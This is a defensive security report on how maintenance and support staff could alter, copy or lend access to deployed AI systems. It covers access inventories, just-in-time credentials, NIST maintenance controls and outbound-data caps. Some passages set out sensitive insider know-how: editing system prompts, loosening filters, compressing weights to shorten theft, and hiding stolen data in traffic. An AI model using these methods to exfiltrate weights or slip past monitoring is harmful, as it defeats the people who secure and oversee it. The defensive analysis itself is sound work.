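# Maintenance and support staff as an attack surface for deployed AI systems

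## The people who service AI systems and what they can reach

A deployed AI system is a trained model that runs on servers and answers requests from the public, businesses or a company's own staff. Like any large computer system, it needs constant servicing. Engineers restart failed machines and install updates, technicians replace broken parts, and support agents unlock customers' accounts. These people need privileged access, which lets them change, copy or switch off what ordinary users can only use. A dishonest staff member could use that access to copy the model, change how it behaves or let an outsider use it, and a careless one could make it possible for someone else to do so.

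In security, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or data, including contractors and suppliers' staff. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could get in, alter something or take something out, and most servicing jobs add to it. Because insiders already have legitimate access, they can tamper with a model or steal it without an elaborate intrusion, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out.

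### One request, from the gateway to the logs

When an office worker asks an AI assistant to find unpaid invoices, the request first reaches a gateway, the server that checks the user's account, counts usage and passes the message on. If the gateway fails, engineers who take turns being on call day and night repair it. Customer-support agents rarely work on the server itself, but their tools may let them reset a password, reopen a suspended account or raise a usage limit. The American research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone with an employee's credentials might be able to reset the counters that cap a customer's usage. The customer could then ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers, a technique called distillation.

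The operator's software places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions often no more than a page or two long, before the user's message. An engineer who can edit this prompt can change the answers every user gets without touching the model. Safety filters, which are usually smaller models or lists of rules, check both the request and the answer and block content such as instructions for making weapons. The engineers who maintain the filters can loosen them or exempt an account from them.

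The message then arrives at an inference server. This machine holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, in memory and uses them to compute the answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The inference server also has the longest list of people looking after it. The AI company's engineers load new versions. If the company rents its machines, as many do, a cloud operator's staff run the building and the underlying software. Data-centre technicians replace processors and drives, and the hardware vendor's engineers diagnose faults and update firmware, the low-level software inside a device. RAND also lists outside specialists hired for narrow jobs, such as configuring servers, managing the cloud bill or handling alerts about possible data leaks. Some customers run a model on their own premises, where their IT department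 also looks after the server.

The model finds the invoices and sends the reminders through agent infrastructure, which is the software, tools, stored memory and credentials (passwords and digital keys) that connect it to the firm's accounts and email. The AI company, the makers of the tools and the customer's own administrators each maintain part of this infrastructure, and an administrator who can read a stored credential can often use it directly, without going through the model. The last component is the logs, which record the request, the answer and, in a well-run system, which members of staff accessed what. Engineers read them to trace faults, and support agents read them to settle complaints. The logs contain customers' private conversations. They are also the evidence a company would use to catch a dishonest insider, so someone who can rewrite them can hide their other actions.

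### Physical access, logins and other people's accounts

Physical access, one of three forms of access, means being in the room with the machine. Technicians and vendors' engineers have it, but so do guards, cleaners and the people who service the air conditioning. RAND stresses that their work need not involve the sensitive system, because "any service that has access to a room" with such a system is enough. A minute alone with a computer can be enough to gain control of it, and the tools are cheap. RAND lists an $80 USB drive that types its own keystrokes into a machine and a $180 USB cable that hides a chip for remote control. Encryption offers limited protection, since an intruder can leave a device behind and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data.

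Login access lets a person work on the system remotely under their own name. Most on-call engineers work this way, and American federal standards have separate rules for maintenance over a network. Much of this access is standing access, which a person holds whether or not a task needs it. Emergency access, often called break-glass access, skips the normal approvals and is meant for outages. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people in operations or the legal department may hold such access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance, sometimes with every relevant encryption key. RAND is particularly worried about this, partly because some of these departments have little technical knowledge and are easier targets.

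In the third form, someone works through another person's account. The classic case is the breach of the American retailer Target, which exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. According to RAND, the attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to get into Target's network. No one at the contractor had to be dishonest. This is the best argument for taking insider threats seriously even in a company that trusts its staff completely, because restricting a technician's access also restricts what a thief can do with the technician's password.

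The forms of access can combine, as they did in 2004 when a gang tried to steal £229 million from corporate accounts at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. The bank's own security supervisor brought two hackers into the building several times and told colleagues who asked that they had come for a card game. This account comes from The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), published after the trial, with the detective who led the investigation as its source. RAND cites the case as one in which attackers posed as overnight janitors and fitted keyloggers, which record everything a user types. That version goes back to a press article of April 2005, when the police were still investigating, and it is wrong about how the attackers got in. Before the trial, iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* had already mentioned an official denial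 that cleaners had fitted the devices.

The hackers used ordinary commercial keylogging software and no special hardware. Ando's BBC report on the convictions, *The big heist that came so close*, describes how they installed it from a USB stick and returned a few days later to collect the usernames and passwords of every employee who had used the machines. They used these to order transfers to accounts abroad, but the transfers failed and the bank lost nothing. The bank credited its own systems and controls, while The Register attributes the failure to a mistake in one field of the transfer form.

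RAND's remark about access to a room still holds, but the true story is worse for a defender than the one about janitors. A bank can check cleaners' identity cards and keep strangers out of the trading room at night, but it is harder to guard against the man in charge of the guards. In this case, he had turned down the sensitivity of the security cameras so that they missed what happened on the trading floor. He was given away by evidence he couldn't reach or lacked the skill to fake: tampered computers that staff noticed on the Monday, footage from street cameras, and the suspicions of colleagues who, Ando reports, had begun to wonder why he was asking about extra access badges.

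### What an insider can do with the access

The first harm is altering the system. An insider might change the weights, but could often get the same effect more easily by editing the system prompt, loosening a filter or giving the model's tools more permissions. The second is copying weights or data out of the system without permission (exfiltration). The third is selling or lending access to someone who should not have it, which an insider can do without taking anything or changing the model. For example, a support agent might reopen a banned account for money. Bribery of support staff is an old problem in other industries.

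A company can restore an altered system from a clean copy once it notices the change, and it can revoke lent access, but neither step reverses what happened in the meantime. It cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights, and whoever holds that copy can remove the safety training.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give a similar list for the models that companies use internally, which insiders may misuse, exfiltrate or maliciously modify. They also note that companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the safety filters of the public product, for testing and research. An insider who lends out access to one of these gives the borrower something that no ordinary customer can buy.

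It is hard to know how often any of this has happened at AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft. Neither is very reassuring, because copying a model doesn't remove the original, so the owner may never notice.

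### Malicious, bribed, coerced, deceived and careless insiders

A malicious insider acts out of conviction, resentment or greed, and may have planned to do so before taking the job. RAND describes intelligence services that train people, then help them become strong candidates for sensitive posts. A bribed insider acts for a payment from outside, while a coerced one acts under threat to themselves or their family. Recruiters can also create the threat by persuading an employee to commit a small breach, such as copying a single file, then explaining how serious it was and threatening to report it unless the employee keeps helping.

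These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. The Sumitomo supervisor claimed that the gang had coerced him and threatened his family, but he later admitted conspiracy to steal. Ando reports that cameras had caught the supervisor laughing and joking with the hackers as he showed them to a terminal. A company that sees only the odd behaviour needs to stop the act whatever the insider's motive.

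Deceived insiders get less attention than they should. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide who he is and what he wants, and can claim an identity and a purpose that suit the employee's beliefs. He might pose as a campaigner for openness to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. Even a payment can look innocent, for instance as a fee for trying out a new product. Most people imagine that a spy must reveal himself to recruit someone, and that a loyal employee would then refuse and report him. But the employee may believe he is doing something harmless or good, and not know there is a foreign agent to report. A company therefore learns little about this risk by asking staff whether they would ever betray it, whereas limiting what one person can do alone works regardless of what that person has been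 told.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to careless insiders, who mean no harm but reuse passwords, leave keys in shared code or misconfigure servers. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on protecting the techniques behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how feasible various attacks were. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these attacks rely on a defender's mistake and take hardly any skill.

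### The five security levels

Companies and policymakers commonly describe the protection of model weights using a scale that RAND developed from interviews with 32 experts. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system can probably withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of those classes and give a rough size for each operation.

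| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money and skill but significant access |
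| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders enter only at SL3 because RAND defined the attackers below it, the amateurs of SL1 and the opportunists of SL2, as having no access to the organisation before they start. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. It acknowledges that SL2 leaves insiders out and that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

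Some SL2 measures hamper a dishonest employee. Staff must use hardware security keys for sensitive work, and the system keeps a record of that work that they can add to but not edit. But the whole development team may still have access to the weights. At SL3 the company has to cut the number of people with access, make them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, run an insider-threat programme, and include the air conditioners among the things it secures.

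SL3 is also the level meant to protect against an insider acting alone or with ordinary criminals. Each class of attacker in the scale has all the abilities of the classes below it, so protecting against a technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5. RAND judged SL5 unachievable when it published the scale in 2024.

RAND designed the scale to measure protection against the theft of weights, and left attacks on a model's integrity and misuse through its normal interfaces out of scope. This limit matters particularly for maintenance staff, because a company could meet SL3 in full and still have a support agent who sells accounts or an engineer who can rewrite the system prompt unobserved.

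Estimates of the leading companies' security levels differ by up to one level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and added that no one states this publicly. This difference determines whether a company's defences take maintenance and support staff into account at all, whereas for outside hackers it would only be a difference of degree.

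## Listing, cutting and time-limiting access

A company can limit its staff's access to a deployed model in four steps. It first lists everyone who can reach the model weights, the logs and the serving configuration (the settings that govern how the model answers, such as the system prompt and safety filters). It then removes access that no task needs, replaces most of the rest with short sessions that expire automatically, and revokes people's access when they leave the company. The list has to come first because the company can't restrict access it doesn't know about.

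### Finding every route to the model

A company can usually list the accounts with permission to read the weights, but that list leaves out indirect routes. An inference server, for example, reads the weights under its own account, and anyone who can change what the server runs can use that account. Engineers normally make such changes through the deployment pipeline, the automated system that installs new code and settings on the servers. An engineer without permission to open the weights may still be able to edit the code that the pipeline installs, and the server will run that code with its own permissions. At SL2, RAND expects the security team to track devices, services and automated processes as well as individuals. It also puts code that can access the weights under the same rules as the weights themselves.

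Password resets are another indirect route, because a help-desk worker who can reset an engineer's password or register a new security key for them can log in as that engineer. RAND groups resets with urgent-access routes and tools that let an administrator work inside another user's account. It warns that companies often neglect these alternatives while strengthening the main login. Finding a weak one takes an attacker time, but using it is fairly easy. Attackers got into the software company Citrix by guessing passwords through an old email login that lacked the newer protections. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left an administration console open to the internet with no password.

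Forgotten copies also belong on the list. RAND mentions backups, checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training) and copies a researcher meant to delete. Uber lost user data from database backups it kept in a less secure environment than the live system.

The practical method is to work backwards from each copy of the weights, each configuration file and each log store. The security team notes which accounts can read or change it, then who can take over or give instructions to those accounts, and repeats this until no new names appear. The people who run the access system itself must be on the list, since they can grant themselves anything. For an imaginary AI company, the result might look like this, with each person counted once:

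| Route | People found | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Named on a permission list | 140 | Removes those with no current need and gives the rest timed sessions |
| Can edit what the deployment pipeline installs | 120 | Moves sensitive code and settings to a separate pipeline that few people can edit |
| Can reset the login of someone in the rows above | 60 | Leaves resets of privileged accounts to a small team that checks identity in person |
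| Can read backups, old checkpoints or test copies | 50 | Deletes the copies or moves them into the protected store |
| Has a vendor's or contractor's remote login | 30 | Closes the logins and opens one only for a specific job |

The permission lists named 140 people, but 400 could reach something that matters.

### Cutting access and putting the rest on a timer

Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its tasks require. At SL1, RAND accepts a rough version with a few roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, which could leave every engineer with the same rights. At SL2, the security team must frequently remove permissions that people don't need. Usage records help identify these. If nobody has used a permission for three months, the company can usually withdraw it and see whether anyone objects. Some rarely used permissions are vital, such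 as the right to restore a system from backup after a disaster, but people can request those when they need them.

Under RAND's SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. These limits are expert judgements and cover only the weights, not the system prompt or the filters.

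RAND also says that no one should have persistent access at SL3, and gives periodic renewal of permissions as one way to achieve this. This is a loose standard, because quarterly renewal still allows three months of standing access at a time, and managers with a long list of renewals tend to approve them all.

Just-in-time access is stricter. Suppose an inference server starts reporting memory errors. The monitoring system opens a ticket and assigns it to the engineer on call, who requests administrator rights on that server alone for two hours. The access system checks that the ticket is open and assigned to this engineer, and that the rights fit the fault. It then issues a credential that expires after two hours. If the repair takes longer, the engineer has to ask again.

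The ticket is a check only if someone or something other than the engineer opened it. Otherwise a dishonest engineer can invent a fault and request access to fix it. The rights must also be narrow, since a two-hour session with control of every server is barely an improvement on permanent access. Each request also delays a repair by at least a few minutes, and engineers who find the system too slow will look for ways around it.

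Counting the person-hours during which someone holds access gives a rough measure of the gain. In a month of 730 hours, 400 people with standing access make 292,000 person-hours of exposure. This figure includes nights and weekends because a stolen password works then too. If the company instead grants 60 sessions of two hours each, the total falls to 120 person-hours, a reduction of more than 99.9 per cent. With sessions, a thief would also have no open access to use for at least five-sixths of the month.

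The inventory matters because one forgotten account with standing access adds 730 person-hours of access a month, about six times as much as all 60 sessions together.

But person-hours don't capture how much damage a person can do in a single session. RAND notes that some leading models were already a terabyte or larger in 2024. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry nine terabytes in two hours, so an engineer with unrestricted access to the weights could copy such a model well within a two-hour session. Rewriting a system prompt takes seconds. A dishonest engineer can also wait for a genuine fault and do the damage during a session that looks legitimate. Person-hours are therefore a good measure of the risk from stolen passwords but not of the risk from a patient insider. A company should at least count them separately for each kind of access, so that an hour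 spent restarting a server isn't treated the same as an hour with access to the weights.

### Ending access when people leave

On 24 September 2018, an engineer who had resigned from the networking company Cisco about five months earlier got into its cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines (software-based computers that share physical servers). The virtual machines ran Webex Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*, more than 16,000 accounts shut down, some for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. The engineer pleaded guilty and received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

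His work on the platform team had given him access to the servers that Cisco rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he used his AWS key to delete the machines. An AWS key is a long password that programs use, and it can keep working after the company has closed its owner's email account and collected their badge. If this key stayed live throughout, it alone accounted for more than 3,500 person-hours of exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack* notes that the court documents give no reason for what he did. It is therefore hard to say what warning signs a manager could have looked for, but cancelling the key would have stopped him whatever his motive.

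Cisco could rebuild its virtual machines, and prosecutors said no customer data was compromised. If a former employee used a key that still worked to copy an AI company's weights, the company could not undo the damage.

When someone leaves, the company should therefore use the inventory to revoke their access, since the personnel file won't list keys. The company closes the person's accounts, ends any open sessions and cancels keys issued in the person's name. It also changes every shared password or key the person could have read, and checks for scheduled programs that still run under the old account. This should all happen on the person's last day or, in a dismissal, before the dismissal meeting ends. Job changes within the company need the same treatment, because an engineer who moves from operations to research otherwise keeps the old permissions and gains new ones.

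Contractors' access is harder to cut on time, because the AI company may not hear for weeks that a vendor's technician has resigned. Its contracts should require notice on the same day. Just-in-time access is a useful backstop, since no one has to remember to revoke a credential that expires after two hours. The company may also want to suspend someone's access while they still work there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, includes doing so when signs of risk emerge.

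In a case similar to Cisco's, a judge sentenced another man to a year and a day in prison for damaging his former employer's network and ordered him to repay $193,258.10 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Maryland Man Sentenced to Prison for Intentionally Damaging the Computers*).

### NIST's maintenance controls and a failed GPU server

Repairs bring in outside people and equipment that a company's own access system may not cover. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for the federal government, addresses them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The current text appears in *Maintenance (MA)* from FedRAMP, the programme that sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies. The maintenance family has 28 controls and enhancements, most of which concern planned work, tools, remote maintenance and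 personnel.

An inference server may fail because one of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the model's calculations, has broken. The weights are in the GPUs' memory, and there may be another copy on the server's drive, next to log files with users' requests. The company first moves traffic to other machines. Under MA-2, the control on planned work, it then approves, monitors and records the repair.

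If the vendor wants to diagnose the fault remotely, MA-4 requires the company to approve and monitor the connection, use strong authentication, keep records and close the session when the work ends. A stricter enhancement requires the vendor's engineer to work from a computer about as secure as the server. Alternatively, the company can remove the faulty part from the system and wipe it before the diagnosis, then inspect and wipe it again before reconnecting it.

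If the diagnosis fails, a technician arrives with a laptop and a USB stick of test programs. Both are maintenance tools under MA-3. CSF Tools' *MA-3* describes such tools as equipment from outside the approved system, brought in specifically for diagnosis and repair. The company has to approve the tools, inspect them for tampering and check the stick for malicious code before anyone plugs it in. This is one of the most useful checks in the family, because an attacker can cheaply buy a USB device that types its own commands.

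Under MA-5, the company keeps a list of authorised maintenance staff and assigns someone competent to supervise anyone who lacks the necessary authorisation, for example by escorting them. A vendor sometimes has to send someone who is not on the list, at little or no notice. As a form of just-in-time access for these outsiders, NIST's commentary, which Open Security Architecture reprints, allows a temporary credential that is valid once or for a very short time.

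One enhancement of MA-5 matters more for AI than any of these rules. Before a technician without clearance starts work, the company must clear all memory that loses its contents without power and remove or disconnect all permanent storage. For the GPU server, that means shutting it down, which erases the weights from memory, and then taking out the drives. Even if an escort misses something, the technician can't copy the weights because they are no longer on the machine. Some faults appear only when the server is running a large model. For those, the company can load a dummy model of the same size, filled with random numbers, and let the technician test with that.

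If the server has to leave the building, someone must explicitly approve its removal, and the company must wipe it first. If the company can't wipe a broken drive, the safe course is to destroy it, even if the vendor wanted it back. After the repair, the company has to check that its security controls still work, because a technician may, for example, have opened a management port for testing and forgotten to close it.

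MA-7, a smaller control, lets an organisation restrict on-site repairs and send equipment to trusted facilities because, as Open Security Architecture's *MA-07 Field Maintenance* explains, work in the field may get less rigorous checks. Sending a GPU server away means more transport, so it makes sense only after the server is wiped. MA-6, another smaller control, requires spare parts or support within a set time. This helps security as well as reliability, because a company with a spare server in the rack has no reason to hurry an unknown technician past the checks.

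A cloud provider's obligations here depend on its FedRAMP class. The basic rules on planned work, remote maintenance and personnel apply in classes B, C and D. Only class D, the strictest of the three, requires clearing the memory and removing the drives, while class C requires just an escort. None of the three includes the enhancements that require someone to approve each remote session, review its logs for odd behaviour and verify that the connection has closed. They also omit the rule that people who work near the system without an escort, such as air-conditioning engineers, need authorisation. SP 800-53 has general logging rules elsewhere, so a provider may do some of this anyway, but an AI company should still ask about these controls by name rather than rely on the certificate.

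There is also no official AI version of NIST's maintenance rules. NIST is preparing sets of controls for AI systems, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues adds AI-specific guidance to many NIST controls but has no section on maintenance, because it starts with measures that take years to prepare. It leaves NIST's own maintenance rules in force, so companies have to work out for themselves that "volatile information storage" includes a GPU holding model weights.

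### Approving the cloud provider's access

An AI company that rents its machines also has to limit access by people it doesn't employ. The large cloud providers sell, or give away, systems that request the customer's approval before support staff open the customer's data. That data includes model weights if an AI company stores them in the cloud, and may include staff conversations if the customer is a business using a hosted model.

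Microsoft's version, for its Azure cloud, is called Customer Lockbox. When a customer reports a problem, a support engineer first tries to solve it with standard tools and the service's diagnostic data. If that fails, the engineer requests more rights through an internal just-in-time system. The system takes into account how much the engineer wants to access and how well protected the engineer's login is, and may also require approval from a Microsoft manager. If the work needs direct access to customer data, the customer receives an email and can read the original support ticket before deciding whether to approve the request. Approval lasts for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

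Lockbox covers services including virtual machines, storage and Azure's OpenAI service. It is free, but Miller (2026) notes in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that customers need a support plan from Microsoft, so those who buy support from another firm may be unable to use it. He also recommends sending requests only to the people responsible for the data, because approvers who get too many alerts stop reading them.

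Lockbox works poorly with a customer's own just-in-time access because Microsoft recognises only approvers who already hold the right role when it starts to process a request. An administrator who activates the role after the email arrives is too late. The customer can avoid this by giving somebody the role permanently, but for requests that concern its whole Azure directory, that used to mean a Global Administrator, who can do far more than approve requests. In June 2026, Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reported a new role whose single permission should cover approving and rejecting such requests. A permanent approver with only that permission is a much smaller risk than a permanent Global Administrator.

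Google's equivalent, Access Approval, also requires an authorised person at the customer to agree before Google's staff can open the data. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* adds that customers can revoke an active approval at any time and that a cryptographic signature protects each request. Google manages the signing key by default, but a customer can use its own. If the customer combines this with another product, which shows why someone wants to use an encryption key and lets the customer refuse, Google can process a request only with the customer's signature, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise to ask.

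The systems differ most during an outage. Microsoft sends no Lockbox request in an emergency that needs urgent action outside its standard procedures, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, or when it faces a legal demand. Google may approve a request automatically to deal with a time-sensitive outage, but it records the approval as automatic so the customer can find it later. It turns automatic approval off for two of its products with stricter data controls, including one for data that must stay within the European Union.

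Either system is a real improvement for a customer worried about routine snooping by support staff, but neither offers much protection against a provider's employee who can misuse the emergency exception. Miller therefore advises customers to manage encryption keys properly first and treat Lockbox mainly as a source of audit records. Cloud designs that shut the operator's staff out of a running machine offer stronger protection.

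### Emergency access

Companies keep emergency routes because the approval system can fail along with other systems. If an outage takes down the server that checks logins, an engineer may be unable to log in to repair it. The person who approves requests may be asleep or on a plane. During a serious security incident, a ten-minute wait may also do more harm than the access would.

RAND describes attackers who create an emergency by disrupting a critical service, expecting staff to bypass some of their defences in their hurry to restore it. Its example is an engineer who connects a debugging device to a system that should stay isolated from outside networks. Lapses happen even without such pressure. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year.

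At SL5, RAND allows no emergency exceptions to security rules, even to restore a system that is down because of a critical fault. If someone loses a key that protects the weights, the data it protected is permanently lost because there is no way to recover it. A company could accept this for a research model that it uses internally, provided it keeps other protected copies. Few companies would accept the rule in full for a public service that hospitals or banks depend on, because a long outage would itself cause harm.

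Engineers can fix most outages without reading the weights, for example by restarting machines, redirecting traffic or restoring an earlier configuration. Microsoft says that its "break glass" events are rare and in most cases don't require access to customer data. An AI company can therefore give on-call engineers emergency access for restoring the service, and limit separate emergency access to the weights to very few people. An attacker who causes an outage then gains much less from the emergency response. As early as SL3, RAND rules out a "force submit" function that lets an engineer change security-relevant code without the usual second approval.

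The remaining emergency access needs limits that apply automatically. The credential should belong to a named person, open only the systems covered by that emergency route, and expire after a few hours. Using it should immediately alert the security team and at least one manager who isn't working on the outage. Afterwards, the company should change the credential so that any saved copies stop working.

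Someone who took no part should review each use of emergency access by the next working day, while people still remember what happened. The reviewer compares the commands with the fault and finds out why the normal route wasn't enough. Given RAND's warning, the reviewer should also establish what caused the outage, which is easy to skip once the service is running again. If nobody can explain the outage, the company should treat it as a possible attack and check everything that staff opened, connected or switched off during the repair.

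## Stopping staff from copying model weights

However short the access list is, some staff will have legitimate access to machines that hold the weights, so the company also has to make copying difficult for them. They can take weights out over the network, on a drive plugged into a server, in a backup, or on a discarded drive, or read them from the memory of a running machine.

| Route | Staff who could use it | Main defence | What could still go wrong |
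|---|---|---|---|
| Network connection | On-call engineers, cloud administrators | A cap on outgoing data, and tools with no command for reading the weights | A slow copy that nobody notices |
| Drive plugged into the server | Technicians, vendors' engineers | Disabled ports, escorts, encryption | Someone reaches the decrypted weights |
| Backups and old checkpoints | Storage administrators | Fewer copies, and encryption with keys held elsewhere | One person can reach both the file and the key |
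| Failed or discarded drives | Technicians, recycling firms | Encryption from first use, then destruction | A drive goes missing before anyone counts it |
| Memory of a running server | Cloud staff, technicians with special equipment | Confidential computing | Someone attacks the hardware itself |

### Copies, keys and discarded drives

The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies, because a thief needs only one and can pick the least protected. At SL2, RAND wants the weights stored only on servers, not laptops, and expects the company to either block unauthorised copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, it wants the weights in a central store on dedicated machines.

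Encryption protects the copies that remain. RAND asks for 128-bit keys at SL1 and 256-bit keys at SL2, but nobody can guess either by trial and error, so against insiders, who holds the key matters more than its length. If storage administrators can copy the encrypted file but can't get the key, and key administrators can release the key but can't reach the file, a theft takes two people. In a small operations team, one person can easily end up with both jobs, so the company has to check that nobody has.

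Separate keys create a new target. The weights of a large model may fill a terabyte, while a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and fits on a sticky note. RAND reports that many people think the full weights are too large to steal through side channels, which are the electrical signals, sounds and other traces that a computer gives off as it runs. A key is small enough, and RAND cites an experiment that extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. A company should therefore keep its master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and never outputs it.

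Discarded drives are an old weakness, and RAND describes waste disposal as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. Overwriting a modern solid-state drive may miss data, because the drive keeps spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach, and a dead drive can't be overwritten at all. If the drive has only ever held encrypted data, the company can make the contents useless by destroying the key, even if the drive is dead. It should still shred the drive finely enough to break every memory chip, since a coarse shredder can leave some whole. Someone other than the technician who removed the drives should match their serial numbers to the inventory, because a recycler's certificate can't reveal a missing drive if the company doesn't know how many it sent.

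None of this protects a running server, which has to decrypt the weights in order to use them.

### Tools that can't read the weights

Most work on a model doesn't require anyone to read the weights. An engineer investigating bad answers can run a fixed set of test questions and look at error counts and temperatures. The engineer can also compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights, with the checksum of the approved version. If the two match, the weights on the server are intact and the fault is elsewhere.

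The copy-resistant software that RAND requires at SL3 should offer only a few simple functions and contain as little outside code as possible. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances alone, so every external connection to the system that stores the weights also needs specialised hardware.

Debugging tools are the most likely weakness in such a design. When a program crashes, many systems save the contents of its memory to a file so that engineers can find the cause. On an inference server, that file may contain some of the weights, and the system may automatically send it to a folder that the whole engineering team can open. The company should stop inference servers from saving these files or protect the files as strictly as the weights.

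Restricted tools also make the number of people with access less important. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A person who can only send questions to the model adds far less risk than one who can open the file containing the weights, so a company with good tools can let more people do their jobs.

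### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief would need about 116 days to send it over a network at 100 kilobytes per second, but only about eight minutes to copy it to a drive that writes two gigabytes per second.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a thief could compress a model if willing to spend computing power on repairing it afterwards. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

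The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, but the ratio is nearer 14 and applies to weights that take up 16 bits each. The trillion-parameter model in the example already uses only eight bits per parameter, so the same method would shrink it about sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes, and cut the copying time from 116 days to about 17. Dividing by 16 would give seven days, which is too short for this model.

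| How the copy leaves | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Network, at 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 17 days |
| Network, hidden in a tenth of that traffic | 1,157 days | 166 days |
| Drive, at 2 gigabytes per second | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 72 seconds |

It is unclear how well the result carries over to large models. Brown and colleagues compressed a seven-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per parameter, and its MMLU score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though they also did much less to repair it. But they found that larger models within one family were easier to compress. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 still looked nearly intact at 0.1 bits per parameter, judging by how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. They didn't run full tests on that model, so nobody knows whether it would still have worked. A company shouldn't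 assume that it has 17 days, because if the compressed model did work, and the same held for the trillion-parameter model, the 116 days would shrink to about a day and a half.

### Capping outgoing data

Brown and colleagues regard a strict cap on outgoing data as one of the simplest and most effective defences. The company works out how much data a server needs to send to its users and blocks anything above that.

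A typical user of a text-only service receives an estimated ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A connection of 100 kilobytes per second can carry that for 288,000 users if they spread their requests evenly over the day. The cap has to apply to each group of servers separately, because a service with 100 million such users sends out three terabytes of text a day. A single cap for the whole company would have to allow that much traffic, which is enough to send out the entire uncompressed model in eight hours.

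The company can also inspect outgoing traffic and block anything that doesn't look like a normal answer. A thief then has to hide the stolen data inside genuine answers, and by the paper's estimate can use only about a tenth of the traffic this way. Inspection therefore makes the theft take about ten times as long, which more than cancels the time saved by compressing the weights sevenfold.

A cap only slows the theft, so it helps very little unless the company also monitors its traffic. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance per day. At that rate, the thief succeeds 89 per cent of the time if the copy takes 116 days and 98 per cent of the time if it takes 17. At 5 per cent per day, the thief's chances are about 0.3 per cent over 116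 days and 42 per cent over 17.

Video makes caps on outgoing data much harder to use. Half an hour of video a day per user takes 37,500 times as much data as ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the ones that send pictures, sound and video to users, and limiting the connection between the two to what the language model needs to send.

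RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports caps for text services, but not for services that send large files. RAND includes caps at SL4 and wants hardware to enforce them, so that an administrator can't raise the limit in software.

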